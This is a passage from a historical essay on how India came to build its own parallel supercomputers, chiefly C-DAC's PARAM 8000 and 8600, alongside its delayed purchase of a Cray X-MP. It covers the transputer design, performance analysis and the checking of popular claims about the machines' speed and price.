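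CHIPPS had a civilian purpose much closer to that of the weather Cray. Patnaik says it was intended mainly for weather forecasting and radio astronomy. The Centre for Development of Telematics (C-DOT), which the government had set up to develop digital telephone exchanges, built the machine. In February 1988 the Department of Science and Technology gave C-DOT a contract for a parallel computer with a peak of 640 Mflops, and C-DOT also set itself a target of 200 Mflops sustained. Three months after awarding that contract, the same department signed the contract with Cray Research for the X-MP/14.

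The department was therefore paying for an Indian forecasting computer and an American one at the same time. It probably saw CHIPPS as insurance, since two years of talks had shown that a Cray could arrive late.

### What India was already doing

The National Aeronautical Laboratory in Bangalore had a parallel computer, the Flosolver, before the government launched any of these projects. The laboratory began work on it in 1986 and had the first version running that December. It linked four Intel 8086 processors, each with a companion chip for floating-point arithmetic. Patnaik says that the engineers needed a powerful computer for aerodynamics, that their existing UNIVAC could not do the work, and that similar projects abroad had influenced them. He does not mention the Cray among these reasons. India had been trying to buy one for about two years by then, so the engineers surely knew of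 the difficulty, but they had enough other reasons to build the Flosolver.

The laboratory lacked the money to go much further. When it brought out a more powerful Flosolver in 1993, Down To Earth quoted its former director, R. Narasimha, as saying that this was to have been India's first parallel supercomputer, but "we could not get funds for it earlier". His remark is good evidence that Indian engineers wanted to build such a machine before they had the money. It also complicates the idea that the refusal made the government generous. The government gave 370 million rupees to a new centre, C-DAC, that in Patnaik's words was starting almost from scratch, while a laboratory with a working machine was short of funds. C-DAC's instructions to produce a commercial product may explain the choice, since the Flosolver's builders wanted a tool for their own research.

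Ghoshal and Rajaraman's *An annotated bibliography of research in parallel computing* lists ninety publications from IISc between 1985 and 1991. Many may have appeared after C-DAC's launch, but the starting date shows that Indian academics were also working on parallel machines while the Cray talks were at an early stage.

The Indian projects were following an international trend. Venkataraman describes the Hypercube at the California Institute of Technology, which linked 64 Intel 8086 processors and showed that the approach worked on problems from astrophysics to structural engineering. By early 1989 American companies were selling such machines. A list he reprints from that year includes one from Intel with a peak of 424 Mflops and one from nCUBE with 500. The designers of PACE considered both Intel's newer 80386 chip and the transputer before choosing a Motorola processor. Several firms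 were selling suitable parts just as the Indian projects got going, so India would probably have had some parallel computers by 1990 even without a dispute over the Cray.

However, Venkataraman also noticed that many American scientists were lukewarm about parallel computers at first, because they could always get time on a Cray and did not want to write new programs for an unfamiliar machine. This supports the opposite view, since Indian scientists with easy access to Crays might have felt the same. The shortage of Crays gave them a reason to put up with the extra programming, and it gave Bhatkar and Venkataraman users who had no better option.

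### The older policy of self-reliance

The Indian government had wanted Indian-made computers long before it wanted a Cray. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (1981) that the Department of Electronics had supported computer manufacture at the state-owned Electronics Corporation of India (ECIL) since 1971. ECIL had received about 40 million rupees in grants and loans over the decade and had used Indian know-how to develop the TDC-312 and TDC-316, small computers for science and business. In April 1985, a minister told the Lok Sabha (1985) that under Rajiv Gandhi's electronics policy, India would get technology "from wherever it is available or develop it in our own country". That policy allowed both buying a Cray and building PARAM.

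The earlier effort also contributed directly to the later machines. ECIL supplied the hardware for the first versions of PACE, and its experience with Motorola processors was one of the main reasons Venkataraman's group chose them. BARC later handed the ANUPAM technology to ECIL as well. C-DOT offered an organizational model, since the government had created it as a mission to develop a specific technology, much as it later created C-DAC.

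Self-reliance does not explain the size of C-DAC's budget, however. ECIL had received about 4 million rupees a year for its computer research, while C-DAC received over 120 million, and inflation accounts for only a small part of the difference. Frustration over the Cray is the most likely reason the government became willing to spend so much more on a fast computer, though Gandhi's enthusiasm for technology must have helped. Venkataraman believed that American policy had deprived India of computers, but he credited his own opportunity to "a brief visionary wave" in the late 1980s.

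He called the shortage a "computer drought" and listed four causes: a lack of foreign currency, pressure to buy ECIL's machines, American reluctance to sell large computers after India's 1974 nuclear test, and officials who knew too little about computers to buy them well. India's policy of self-reliance had therefore helped create the shortage that made a Cray so desirable.

### Buying and building at the same time

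India started most of its own supercomputer projects after Washington had agreed to sell it the Cray X-MP/14. The table lists the Cray purchases alongside the Indian projects.

| Date | Cray purchases | Indian projects |
|---|---|---|
| December 1986 | Negotiators reach a tentative agreement on safeguards | Flosolver starts running |
| March 1987 | Reagan approves the sale of a supercomputer | Arunachalam proposes a parallel computer for defence |
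| October 1987 | The two governments sign an agreement for the X-MP/14 | |
| November 1987 | An Indian minister confirms that Washington will not release the X-MP/24 | Parliament discusses the planned centre in Pune |
| February 1988 | | C-DOT gets the CHIPPS contract |
| March 1988 | | C-DAC becomes an autonomous institution |
| May 1988 | India signs a contract with Cray Research | ANURAG formally comes into existence |
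| August 1988 | | C-DAC's first mission begins and PACE gets its funds |
| March 1989 | India dedicates the X-MP/14 in Delhi | |
| August 1991 | American agencies are still arguing over the IISc order | C-DAC delivers the PARAM 8000 |
| 1992 | India withdraws the IISc order in December | BARC builds ANUPAM |

By the time C-DAC's mission began, India had a signed contract for an American supercomputer, so it cannot have founded C-DAC because the refusal left it with nothing else. The timing is still consistent with the refusal having contributed to the decision. An official who had sat through the negotiations, only to get the smaller Cray, could reasonably conclude that India should not depend on the next round of talks.

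It would help to know in which month of 1987 the government made its decision. Before March, it would have been reacting to the deadlock, but by the autumn it already knew that it would get only the smaller model. Patnaik gives only the year, though his emphasis on delay fits the earlier date slightly better.

The cluster of projects in 1988 is weaker evidence than it looks that the refusal caused India to build its own machines, because cheap, capable microprocessors had recently become available to everyone and several laboratories could afford to try them at once. When critics asked why India needed so many parallel computers, Venkataraman argued that India could pay for only one new aircraft, but a parallel computer cost little by comparison, and even a failed project trained people.

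India also kept trying to buy supercomputers. In May 1989, nine months into C-DAC's mission and soon after the Cray was installed in Delhi, Narayanan told the Rajya Sabha that the government was looking to buy one more supercomputer comparable to the X-MP/14, presumably the one for IISc. He was also the minister responsible for C-DAC, and he evidently did not think that an Indian programme made another Cray unnecessary.

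### Why the Bangalore order cannot be the cause

Auerbach (1993) gave American readers a different sequence in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*. Midway through his report on the failed IISc sale, he says that the Indian government, "tired of fighting licensing battles in Washington", set aside $10 million to develop its own supercomputers and succeeded within three years. A reader would naturally assume these battles were over the IISc machine.

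The failed Cray order cannot have caused India to start building its own machines. C-DAC's mission began nine months before Narayanan told parliament about the planned purchase, and C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 sixteen months before India gave up on the order. Auerbach's sentence could be true of the earlier talks over the weather Cray, which he knew about, but his article does not distinguish those talks from the later order. If anything, the PARAM influenced India's decision to give up on the order, since an institute that could get a PARAM had less reason to keep waiting for a Cray.

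The $10 million figure is also doubtful. Auerbach remarks on the coincidence that it equalled the price of the IISc Cray. At the early 1993 exchange rate, it comes to roughly 300 million rupees, the same questionable sum found in later Indian accounts. The budget Narayanan announced was worth more than twice as much in 1988 dollars.

The story that the refusal made India build its own supercomputer was useful to both sides of the American argument over exports, and neither had any reason to mention the Flosolver. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against supercomputer exports, told Auerbach that India "had to develop its own supercomputer" and that this vindicated the policy of making a Cray hard to get. Lisa Kjaer, who handled international trade matters for Cray, said the American government had "essentially created competition" for her company.

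### How a delay became a denial

C-DAC now tells the simpler story. Kuvelkar's 2019 slides say that India planned to buy an American supercomputer, was denied the sale, and founded C-DAC in 1988. His summary of a talk, *C-DAC's PARAM*, also says America denied India the Cray it needed for weather forecasting. Neither mentions that India began using a Cray to forecast its weather in 1989. Kuvelkar joined C-DAC's supercomputing work in 1997, so he was repeating the institution's account, not his own memories. Patnaik, writing closer to the time, had called the same events a delay.

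Popular retellings add dialogue. In the best-known scene, Rajiv Gandhi asks Bhatkar whether India can build a supercomputer, how long it will take and what it will cost. Bhatkar replies that he has only seen a picture of a Cray, but that India can build a supercomputer faster and for less money than it could import one. The scene is best treated as later recollection, because it does not appear in Patnaik's account of C-DAC's founding and no known record from 1987 or 1988 confirms it. Gandhi may well have asked such questions, since he took a close interest in the Cray and in computers generally.

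The records support only part of the answer attributed to Bhatkar. He was right about the time in the sense that C-DAC took three years to deliver PARAM, while India had spent more than four years getting its Cray. But the Cray was running in Delhi more than two years before the PARAM 8000 was ready, and C-DAC's budget was larger than any reported price for the X-MP/14.

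## How did the PARAM 8000 work, and which parts were Indian?

The PARAM 8000 divided a calculation among up to 256 transputers, British microprocessors with built-in links for passing data to one another. C-DAC imported the chips, but its engineers designed the machine and its circuit boards and wrote over a million lines of software for it and its successor, the PARAM 8600. Real programs ran at less than a fifth of the full machine's peak speed, probably in large part because the transputers seldom came near their own peak speeds.

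### The transputer and its links

INMOS, an English company, designed transputers so that engineers could connect many together. The PARAM 8000 used two versions, the T800 and the T805. Each chip had a processor, a little memory and four communication links, each of which connected it to one other transputer. These links saved engineers from adding communication hardware to every node, as they would have had to with an ordinary microprocessor. Bhandarkar (1999), in a newsgroup discussion of old parallel computers, thought this saving was the links' only advantage. He wrote that they were hardly "ultra-high" speed, since they ran at 10 million bits per second.

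That was slow compared with the processor. A floating-point number in the usual double-precision form takes 64 bits, so a link needed at least 6.4 millionths of a second to send one. In that time, a node running at its peak of 4.25 Mflops could do 27 operations. A program therefore ran well only if each node did a lot of arithmetic for every number it sent.

The transputer made communication simple to program. In *High-Performance Computing* (1994), a paper on export controls, the American and Russian specialists Goodman, Levin and colleagues explain that two running processes exchanged data with the same instructions whether they were on one transputer or two. A programmer could test a program on a single chip and then run it on a network without recompiling it. But this worked only for programs already divided into separate processes, and most of Indian scientists' existing programs were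 not.

### From 64 nodes to 256

C-DAC's engineers could consult published guidance on how to put transputers on a board. INMOS's *Transputer Applications Notebook Systems and Performance* (1989) included notes on designing a simple board with several transputers, on starting up a whole network from one memory chip, and on a switch chip, the C004, that could join the links in different patterns. It also described a "worm" program that explored and tested a network of transputers. The PARAM 8000's network was also reconfigurable, so its nodes could form a flat grid for one problem and a tree for another.

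The 64-node prototype of August 1990 would have had a peak of 272 Mflops if its nodes were as fast as the later ones. C-DAC took it to a parallel computing conference in Zurich, held from 10 to 13 September according to the proceedings, Burkhart's *CONPAR 90* (1990). Patnaik writes that scientists there saw that India had built a computer comparable to Europe's. He was not a neutral judge, but the comparison is believable because European firms such as Parsytec were building parallel computers from the same chip.

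The complete machine, which Kuvelkar dates to July 1991 instead of August, had a parallel disk array that spread its data over several disks. 256 processors can use data much faster than a single disk can supply it. If eight disks each hold an eighth of a file, the nodes can read the whole file in about an eighth of the time.

The PARAM 8000 needed a host computer. Kuvelkar describes it as a "back-end compute engine" for the host, which could be an IBM-style PC/AT, a Sun workstation or a MicroVAX. The user worked at the host, and the PARAM did the heavy arithmetic. Some of these hosts were small foreign computers that Indian laboratories already owned, so a laboratory could add a PARAM without giving up its existing equipment.

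The system divided the nodes into separate partitions and gave each user one, so several people could use the machine at once. Someone with 64 nodes had a quarter of the machine's peak speed and did not share those processors. With such an arrangement, however, nodes in one partition can stand idle while another user's job needs more. The design also allowed for specialised nodes to handle disks, graphics, vector arithmetic or signal processing.

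### How a job ran

Suppose an engineer wants to calculate how air flows around a wing. The program covers a flat slice of the surrounding air with a grid of, say, 512 by 512 points and stores four numbers for each point: the air's density, its pressure, and its speed in two directions. It advances in small time steps, calculating each point's new values from the old ones there and at the neighbouring points. Researchers commonly ran such problems this way. *A Multiblock Solution Process For The Navier-Stokes Equations* (Davies and Mushtaq, 1995) describes a program that cut the air around a wing section into blocks for a network of transputers.

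The engineer starts the job from the host, which loads a copy of the program onto each of the 256 nodes. If the nodes form 16 rows of 16, each gets a block of 32 by 32 points, or 1,024 points. Each node's four links suit this arrangement because a block in the middle of the grid has one neighbour on each of its four sides. Each node then receives the starting values for its block and stores them in its own memory.

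A node can calculate new values for the middle of its block on its own. Along the edges it also needs values from the neighbouring blocks, so it keeps copies of their outermost points. Those copies go out of date after each time step, and the nodes have to exchange new ones before continuing. *Supersonic Fluid Flow in Parallel with an Unstructured Mesh* (Williams, 1989) used a similar method on an irregular grid. Where the boundary between two processors ran through a grid point, each processor kept a copy of that point, and the program kept the copies identical.

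The time the exchange takes depends on the size of the blocks. One edge of a 32-by-32 block holds 128 numbers, which a link can send in about 0.8 milliseconds, and the four links can work at the same time. If each point needs 100 operations, the node spends 24 milliseconds on arithmetic at its peak speed, so the exchange adds only about 3 per cent. On a coarser grid of 128 by 128 points, each node would have a block of just 8 by 8. The arithmetic would then take 1.5 milliseconds and the exchange 0.2, adding nearly 14 per cent. Smaller blocks have more edge relative to their area, which is why parallel computers do best on large problems.

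Some information has to travel beyond neighbouring blocks. For instance, all the nodes must use the same time step, which must be short enough for the fastest-moving air anywhere on the grid. Each node calculates its own limit, and the nodes then compare results until they all have the smallest one. A message between nodes at opposite corners of the grid has to cross 30 links, and the nodes may be idle until the answer arrives.

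The slowest node also holds up the rest. INMOS's *Transputer Applications Notebook Architecture and Software* (1989) describes occam, the company's language for the transputer, in which communication was synchronised. Whichever of the sender and receiver was ready first had to wait for the other. If the block nearest the wing needed a fifth more arithmetic than the others, its neighbours would wait for it at every step, their neighbours would soon wait for them, and the whole machine would lose a sixth of its speed.

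After thousands of steps the flow settles down. The nodes then write their blocks to the disk array or send them to the host, which combines them into one picture of the pressure around the wing. According to C-DAC (2002), the Institute of Computer Aided Design in Moscow did this kind of work on a 128-node PARAM 8000, which C-DAC installed in 1991–92. Scientists adapted programs for fluid mechanics and structural analysis to run on it.

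Other jobs need much less communication. In *Digital Image Compression on Parallel Computer Architectures*, Bevinakoppa (1996) ran JPEG compression on the later PARAM 8600. JPEG works on blocks of 8 by 8 image samples, so the nodes could each compress a different part of a picture and combine the parts at the end.

### Why scientists had to rewrite their programs

An old Fortran program for the wing might contain a line that averages the pressure at one point with the pressure at the point to its right. This works on an ordinary computer because the whole grid is in a single memory. On the PARAM 8000, the point to the right might be in another node's memory, which that line could not read. The programmer had to decide how to divide the grid among the nodes, add instructions to send and receive the values at the edges, and make sure that no node calculated with old values.

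Sometimes the method of calculation had to change as well. Many older programs worked across a grid from left to right and immediately used each new value to calculate the next. This often reached an answer in fewer steps on a single processor, but on a parallel computer each node would have to wait for the node on its left, leaving most of the machine idle. A method that took more steps but let the nodes work at the same time could be much faster on 256 nodes.

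C-DAC tried to make this work easier with PARAS, its programming environment, named after a mythical stone that turns iron into gold. By the late 1990s PARAS included a microkernel, a small operating system that ran on every computing node. According to a C-DAC profile of its work, the microkernel started processes, managed memory and delivered messages. A program sent a message to a "port", which worked like a named mailbox, and the microkernel found the port's node. When a program on a computing node needed a file, the microkernel passed the request to a server program elsewhere in the machine.

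That describes PARAS on a later model, the PARAM 9000, and the 1991 version was probably simpler. The PARAM 9000 also came with a library of more than 400 routines for common mathematical tasks, such as solving large sets of equations. The routines already ran in parallel, so a scientist whose program spent most of its time on such a task could call one and have much less to rewrite.

Even with PARAS, scientists needed "a lot of hand-holding", in Patnaik's words, to convert their programs. During its first mission, C-DAC and its partners developed over 40 "application kernels", the central calculations of larger programs, in subjects from oil reservoirs to medical imaging. A kernel could show that a method worked in parallel, but an oil company would still have needed the rest of the program. C-DAC concentrated on converting complete, industry-standard programs only in its second mission.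 In 1998 Outlook India's *100,000,000,000 Barks And Bytes* reported critics' complaint that PARAM buyers still had to write their own software.

### Where the speed went

Real applications on the PARAM 8000 sustained 100 to 200 Mflops, between 9 and 18 per cent of its theoretical peak of 1,088. In *Scalable, Parallel Computers* (1994), the computer designer Gordon Bell called such theoretical figures "peak announced performance". A typical aerodynamic calculation of the period took around a trillion operations. The PARAM 8000 would have finished it in 15 minutes at its peak speed, but at 100 to 200 Mflops it needed between about 80 minutes and 2 hours 45 minutes.

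Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives one possible explanation. It expresses as a formula how much sequential steps limit a parallel computer. If s is the share of the work that is sequential and N is the number of nodes, the program runs faster than it would on one node by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

With 2 per cent sequential work and 256 nodes, the speedup is 1 / (0.02 + 0.98/256), or about 42. Forty-two times 4.25 Mflops is 178 Mflops, which is within Patnaik's range. The sequential work takes up most of the running time because the nodes finish the rest so quickly.

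| Sequential share of the work | Speed-up on 256 nodes | Speed if each node runs at its peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 1,088 Mflops |
| 0.5 per cent | 113 | 478 Mflops |
| 1 per cent | 72 | 306 Mflops |
| 2 per cent | 42 | 178 Mflops |
| 4 per cent | 23 | 97 Mflops |

Sequential work is easy to overlook on a small machine. Patnaik reports that a program for refining protein structures ran 7.45 times faster on eight nodes of ANUPAM, the nuclear scientists' parallel computer in Bombay, than on one, which is 93 per cent of the ideal speedup. If sequential work caused the whole shortfall, it made up about 1 per cent of the program. On 256 such nodes, that 1 per cent would limit the program to running 69 times faster than on one, or 27 per cent of the ideal.

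The table is only an illustration, and it unrealistically assumes that every node runs at its peak speed and never waits for a message. If the nodes ran at half their peak speed, a program with 2 per cent sequential work would reach only 89 Mflops. Many combinations of slow nodes, communication delays and sequential work could produce the 100 to 200 Mflops that C-DAC got.

Slow nodes were probably the largest part of the problem. Patnaik says the machine scaled excellently in many applications, meaning that programs kept getting faster as C-DAC added nodes. On problems of a fixed size, that could not have happened if sequential work had taken up most of the time. If the scaling had been perfect, each node would have sustained between 0.4 and 0.8 Mflops, less than a fifth of its peak. A processor can fall that far short when it waits for memory or when a program doesn't keep its arithmetic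 unit busy.

Slow nodes also make scaling look better, because a node that takes longer over its arithmetic spends a smaller share of its time communicating. Slow nodes may therefore explain both the excellent scalability that Patnaik reports and the disappointing speed.

### The PARAM 8600

At the beginning of 1992, months after it delivered the full machine, C-DAC concluded that the transputer was underpowered. When the project began, a single node had sometimes outperformed a MicroVAX and even a mainframe, but chips were improving quickly. Intel's i860 had a peak of 60 Mflops, 14 times that of the T805 transputer. C-DAC added the i860 to the PARAM design and built the resulting PARAM 8600 during 1992 and 1993.

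The i860 had no links like the transputer's, so C-DAC kept transputers to handle communication. Each node of the PARAM 8600 had one i860 for arithmetic and four transputers for messages, each with four links. C-DAC wanted customers to be able to upgrade a PARAM 8000 by replacing only the boards with the computing nodes. It also extended PARAS so that the new machine looked the same to a programmer as the old one, and Patnaik says programs were easy to move across.

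The wing example shows why one transputer per i860 might not have been enough. At its peak speed, an i860 would finish the arithmetic for 1,024 points in 1.7 milliseconds instead of 24. A single link would still need 0.8 milliseconds to send one edge of the block, almost half as long as the arithmetic. If four links could share each edge, the exchange would take 0.2 milliseconds, or 12 per cent as long as the arithmetic. Communication would still take longer relative to the arithmetic than it had on the PARAM 8000, because C-DAC had made the arithmetic 14 times faster but only quadrupled the number of links.

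Sixteen i860s had a combined peak of 960 Mflops, slightly less than 256 transputers. Amdahl's law suggests that the i860s should still have been much faster, because sequential steps would run on an i860 instead of a slower transputer. With 2 per cent sequential work, the 16-node PARAM 8600 should have reached 738 Mflops if its nodes ran at their peak, compared with 178 for the PARAM 8000.

In practice it sustained the same 100 to 200 Mflops. Sequential work alone could explain this only if it made up between a quarter and more than half of each program, which is unlikely because the programs had scaled well on the PARAM 8000. The i860 must also have been running far below its peak, as the transputer had.

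ANUPAM also used i860s, and its results support this. Eight of its nodes multiplied large matrices at 106 Mflops with a parallel efficiency of 88 per cent, so dividing the work among them reduced the speed by only 12 per cent. But each node would have managed only about 15 Mflops alone, and Patnaik puts a node's peak at 100. The nodes were this far below their peak even though matrix multiplication is one of the easiest jobs for a processor to do at close to full speed.

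C-DAC still gained a good deal from the change, because sixteen nodes now did the work of 256 and a programmer had to divide a problem into far fewer pieces. Patnaik says that one cluster of the PARAM 8600 had the computing power of four clusters of the PARAM 8000. Customers could also buy more nodes and go well beyond the older machine's performance. These speeds are not directly comparable with a Cray's, since a Cray ran suitable programs closer to its peak speed.

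### What C-DAC made and what it bought

Patnaik says of C-DAC's work on the two machines, "Everything was developed from the root level, only the chips were imported." He says the work took more than 300 person-years and produced over a million lines of software. Kuvelkar and Down To Earth also give 300 person-years, but for the PARAM 8000 alone. Over three years, that would mean about 100 people working full time. Even if they had all worked only on software, a million lines would be about 3,300 per person-year. This is a high rate for system software, so the count may include programs that C-DAC's partners helped to write.

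C-DAC's hardware group designed the system boards for the PARAM 8000 and 8600. Down To Earth reported in 1993 that C-DAC trained staff from three Indian companies to make the hardware: the Kerala State Electronics Corporation, Indian Telephone Industries and the engineering firm Thermax. The companies marketed what they made, while C-DAC kept the exclusive right to sell the software.

The PARAM 8000 relied on some foreign products besides its chips. It needed a host computer, and the Sun workstations and MicroVAXes that could serve as its host were American. INMOS supplied an operating system, compilers and other tools for the transputer, which gave buyers of the chips a starting point. For the later PARAM 9000, C-DAC's programming tools included a commercial program from an American company. None of this makes the PARAM less of an Indian design, since American manufacturers also bought chips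 and software from outside suppliers.

Popular accounts make the opposite mistake of understating C-DAC's work. The Better India says that the components "could be bought off the shelves", as if C-DAC only had to assemble a kit. This is partly right about the hardware. Goodman and colleagues thought it was straightforward to assemble several hundred transputers with a peak of several hundred Mflops. One leading maker of transputer boards designed them with commercial software, bought the components, and left the manufacturing to subcontractors. The boards had eight layers of wiring, and Russian factories could have made them without the most advanced equipment.

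The software was much harder. Goodman and colleagues thought the main difficulty with a machine of hundreds of nodes was developing the operating system, debuggers, performance-measurement tools and applications. Intel had spent hundreds of person-years and millions of dollars on its own parallel computers, and without Intel's system software the hardware was "all but useless". C-DAC spent 300 person-years, a comparable effort. The most valuable Indian parts of the PARAM 8000 were therefore PARAS and the converted programs.

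In 1998, P. R. Eknath, C-DAC's chief technical officer, told Outlook India that with the later PARAM 10000, C-DAC had carried out a complex technological exercise without foreign collaboration but had not made a major scientific breakthrough. His description also fits the PARAM 8000. INMOS had invented the transputer, and other firms were already building parallel computers with it. C-DAC showed that a new Indian institution could do the same in three years.

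### How India got the chips

No known British or American record shows whether C-DAC needed an export licence for its transputers and i860s, or who sold them to it. Indirect evidence suggests that Indian laboratories could simply buy them. INMOS had designed the transputer for general sale, and in the early 1990s it was used mainly in control systems rather than supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues reported that INMOS had made over a million transputers, that annual sales exceeded 250,000, and that the principal distributor, SGS-Thomson, had an office in India.

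The best evidence that India could buy British transputers comes from the nuclear scientists at BARC who built ANUPAM. According to Patnaik, their early experiments with transputers used hardware from both INMOS and C-DAC. Britain would presumably have refused a nuclear laboratory before any other Indian buyer. If BARC needed a licence, either Britain granted it or nobody enforced the rule.

India also re-exported transputers. C-DAC installed its 128-node machine in Moscow in 1991–92, when CoCom still existed and Britain belonged to it. Either India had not promised to keep the chips at home, or Britain did not mind where they went once the Cold War was ending.

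The i860 was an American chip, and C-DAC adopted it while officials in Washington were still arguing over whether to let IISc buy a Cray. At least three other Indian laboratories used the i860 at about the same time, so an American ban on selling it to India would have had to fail in at least four cases. BARC got its i860 boards from the Indian company Wipro, so they were on sale in India. The National Aeronautical Laboratory put eight i860s into its latest Flosolver, and the defence laboratory in Hyderabad built a two-node version of its PACE computer around the chip.

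The American agreements with Japan on supercomputers probably did not apply to either chip. They covered complete machines, and a single transputer or i860 fell well below even the older threshold of 100 Mflops. A finished PARAM 8000 would have exceeded the 1991 threshold several times over, but C-DAC assembled the machine in India rather than importing it. British and American rules on electronic components may still have required paperwork for the chips.

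Washington began to raise the 1991 threshold of 195 Mtops only in 1994. Outlook India therefore cannot be right that C-DAC was able to buy its chips because the US limit on computers for India was already 7,000 Mtops when it built the PARAM 8000 and 8600. The magazine probably applied a later rule to the earlier machines. A limit on complete computers would not explain the chip purchases anyway.

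Indian researchers found complete parallel computers much harder to get. Ghoshal and Rajaraman wrote that such machines were widely available in the West but commercial ones had not been available in India, which gave researchers at IISc a motive to build their own. The IISc prototypes included machines based on transputers and on Intel microprocessors.

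## How did the Indian machines compare with the Cray in use?

The Cray was faster than the Indian machines of the early 1990s at weather forecasting, which is the fairest test because the same large program ran on both. A PARAM 8600 took 55 minutes to complete a run that the Delhi Cray finished in 25. But the Indian machines were much cheaper, and they were a great improvement on what some users had. Popular accounts claim that PARAM ranked second in the world in 1990, and that it was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that IISc had ordered and cost $350,000 instead of $10 million. Only the claim about price may be roughly right.

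### Second in the world at Zurich

According to The Better India, C-DAC took a PARAM to an international exhibition, where tests rated the PARAM 8000 at 5 Gflops, making it the second-fastest supercomputer in the world. Other accounts place this at a supercomputing show in Zurich in 1990. The event was almost certainly CONPAR 90, the academic conference to which C-DAC took its 64-node prototype that September. The prototype's theoretical peak was about 272 Mflops, so it could not have run at 5 Gflops. Even the full PARAM 8000, a year later, had a peak of only about 1 Gflops.

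The prototype was also far from the second-fastest computer in the world. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado had owned a four-processor Cray X-MP/48 since 1986. NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP* gives its peak as 941 Mflops, more than three times the prototype's. NCAR switched the Cray off on 30 September 1990, 17 days after the Zurich conference closed, because a newer Cray had replaced it. On *Talk:PARAM*, where Wikipedia editors discuss the PARAM article, one contributor names Japanese machines from Fujitsu and Hitachi that were also faster than PARAM.

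A ranking at the conference is harder to rule out. The same contributor looked for a record of benchmarks there and found none. Another replied that the article behind the claim had ranked PARAM second among only the machines at the show, and that a Japanese team had failed to get its computer working. Patnaik, who thanks Bhatkar for a technical report on C-DAC's machines, mentions no ranking in his account of the conference. An exhibitor may well have compared the computers running in the hall. Second place among those would have been a good result for a two-year-old institution, but it would not have shown how PARAM compared with the world's fastest computers, which are not taken to conferences.

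### Where "28 times" came from

Auerbach wrote in March 1993 that the latest PARAM was "28 times more powerful" than the Cray India had agreed to buy, but far less powerful than the most advanced Crays. He did not say how the machines' power was measured. The newsletter item that Halan relayed a week later gives the PARAM 8600 a reported peak of 6 Gflops, with 256 "parallel" and 64 "sequential" processors.

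Since each node of the PARAM 8600 had one i860 and four transputers, these were presumably 64 i860s and 256 transputers. Patnaik gives 60 Mflops for an i860, so 64 of them had a peak of 3.84 Gflops. Getting to 6 Gflops requires using the chip's higher rating of 80 Mflops, which applied to shorter, less precise numbers, and adding the peak of the transputers, which were there to carry messages. The total is then 6.2 Gflops. Without the transputers it is 5.1 Gflops, which may be where later writers got the 5 Gflops they gave for the older PARAM 8000.

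The PARAM's peak of 6 Gflops was 25.5 times the 235 Mflops peak of one processor in NCAR's X-MP. The first X-MPs, from 1982, had a slower clock and a peak of about 210 Mflops per processor, which brings the ratio to 28.6, so somebody may have divided the PARAM's peak by that of a single early X-MP processor. But the two prices Auerbach quotes in his next paragraph, $10 million and $350,000, also have a ratio of 28.6, so he or his source may have turned a claim about cost into a claim about power. Neither calculation involves running a program on the two machines.

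A better estimate uses sustained speeds. BARC's *Anupam super-computer systems*, an article from about the end of 2000, reports that a later ANUPAM with 64 i860s sustained 400 Mflops. NCAR's X-MP averaged 225 Mflops across its whole workload, or 56 per processor. On those figures, the 64 i860s together were about seven times as fast as one X-MP processor. This probably overstates the Indian machine's advantage, because the NCAR average included untuned programs, while users of an Indian parallel machine had to adapt their programs before they could run them.

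Comparisons still relied on peak speeds. In 1996 Martin and Raghuram wrote that C-DAC's latest PARAM, at 2 Gflops, was theoretically ten times as powerful as Cray's J-90. A J-90 could hold many processors, each with a peak of 200 Mflops, so this comparison, too, was between a whole PARAM and a single Cray processor.

### What $350,000 bought

Neither Auerbach nor the newsletter says how many nodes a customer got for $350,000. Auerbach says the price attracted PARAM's foreign buyers, especially two Russian institutes. The PARAMs that C-DAC is known to have sold to Russia by then were 128-node PARAM 8000s, so the price may have been for one of those. A 128-node machine, half the size of the full PARAM 8000, would have had a peak of 544 Mflops and would have sustained perhaps 50 to 100. The same price could not have applied to both the full PARAM 8000 and the 64-i860 machine in the "28 times"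 claim, but a reader of the article would naturally combine the price with that claim and conclude that C-DAC offered about 800 times as much computing per dollar.

The $10 million figure was the original price of the X-MP Cray had built for IISc, so the comparison was between a new PARAM and an obsolete Cray that no longer had a buyer at that price.

Even so, a 128-node PARAM 8000 would have sustained about as much as one X-MP processor averaged at NCAR, for a small fraction of the price. A buyer with a suitable program and the staff to rewrite it could have got a bargain. C-DAC could charge so little partly because the government had paid for the development. At $350,000 each, the 24 machines it had sold by October 1993 would have brought in about 260 million rupees at that year's exchange rate, less than the 370 million its first mission had cost.

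The table compares the four machines. The Cray peak speeds are estimates based on the clock speed of NCAR's X-MP, and the sustained speeds are estimates based on NCAR's average, applied to one and two processors.

| Machine | Peak | Sustained | Memory | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X-MP/24 | 470 Mflops | About 110 Mflops (estimate) | 32 MB | Not sold to India | Requested by early 1985 |
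| Cray X-MP/14 | 235 Mflops | About 56 Mflops (estimate) | 32 MB | $14–20 million | In use in Delhi, March 1989 |
| PARAM 8000, 256 nodes | 1,088 Mflops | 100–200 Mflops | Not known | Not known; $350,000 may be for 128 nodes | August 1991 |
| PARAM 8600, 16 nodes | 960 Mflops | 100–200 Mflops | Not known | Not known | 1992–93 |

According to NCAR's records, it bought its four-processor X-MP in 1986 for $14.6 million and spent another $5.5 million on disks and a large block of extra memory. India's single-processor model cost between $14 million and $20 million, depending on the report. If the reports are roughly right, India paid about as much for one processor as NCAR did for four, though India's price may have included software and other items that NCAR paid for separately.

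The table's sustained figures come from different programs run on different machines, so only running the same job on both could settle which was faster. By those figures, a PARAM 8000 should have been two or three times as fast as the X-MP/14, but a Cray did much better than its average on work with long rows of numbers.

### The weather trials

The forecasting centre in Delhi ran a model of the global atmosphere called T80. It represented wind and temperature as sums of waves around the globe, whereas a simpler model stores their values at points on a grid. The 80 means that the shortest wave fits around the Earth 80 times, so it is about 500 kilometres long at the equator. A coarser version, T21, kept only waves of about 1,900 kilometres or more. Krishna (2025), in *IITM High-Resolution Global Forecast Model v1*, says that India's operational numerical forecasting began with T80.

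This method is awkward for a parallel computer. In the wing example, each node exchanged data only with its neighbours. In T80, the size of each wave depends on the weather all the way around the globe, so each node needs data from many others at every time step. A Cray processor avoided this problem because all the data was in one memory.

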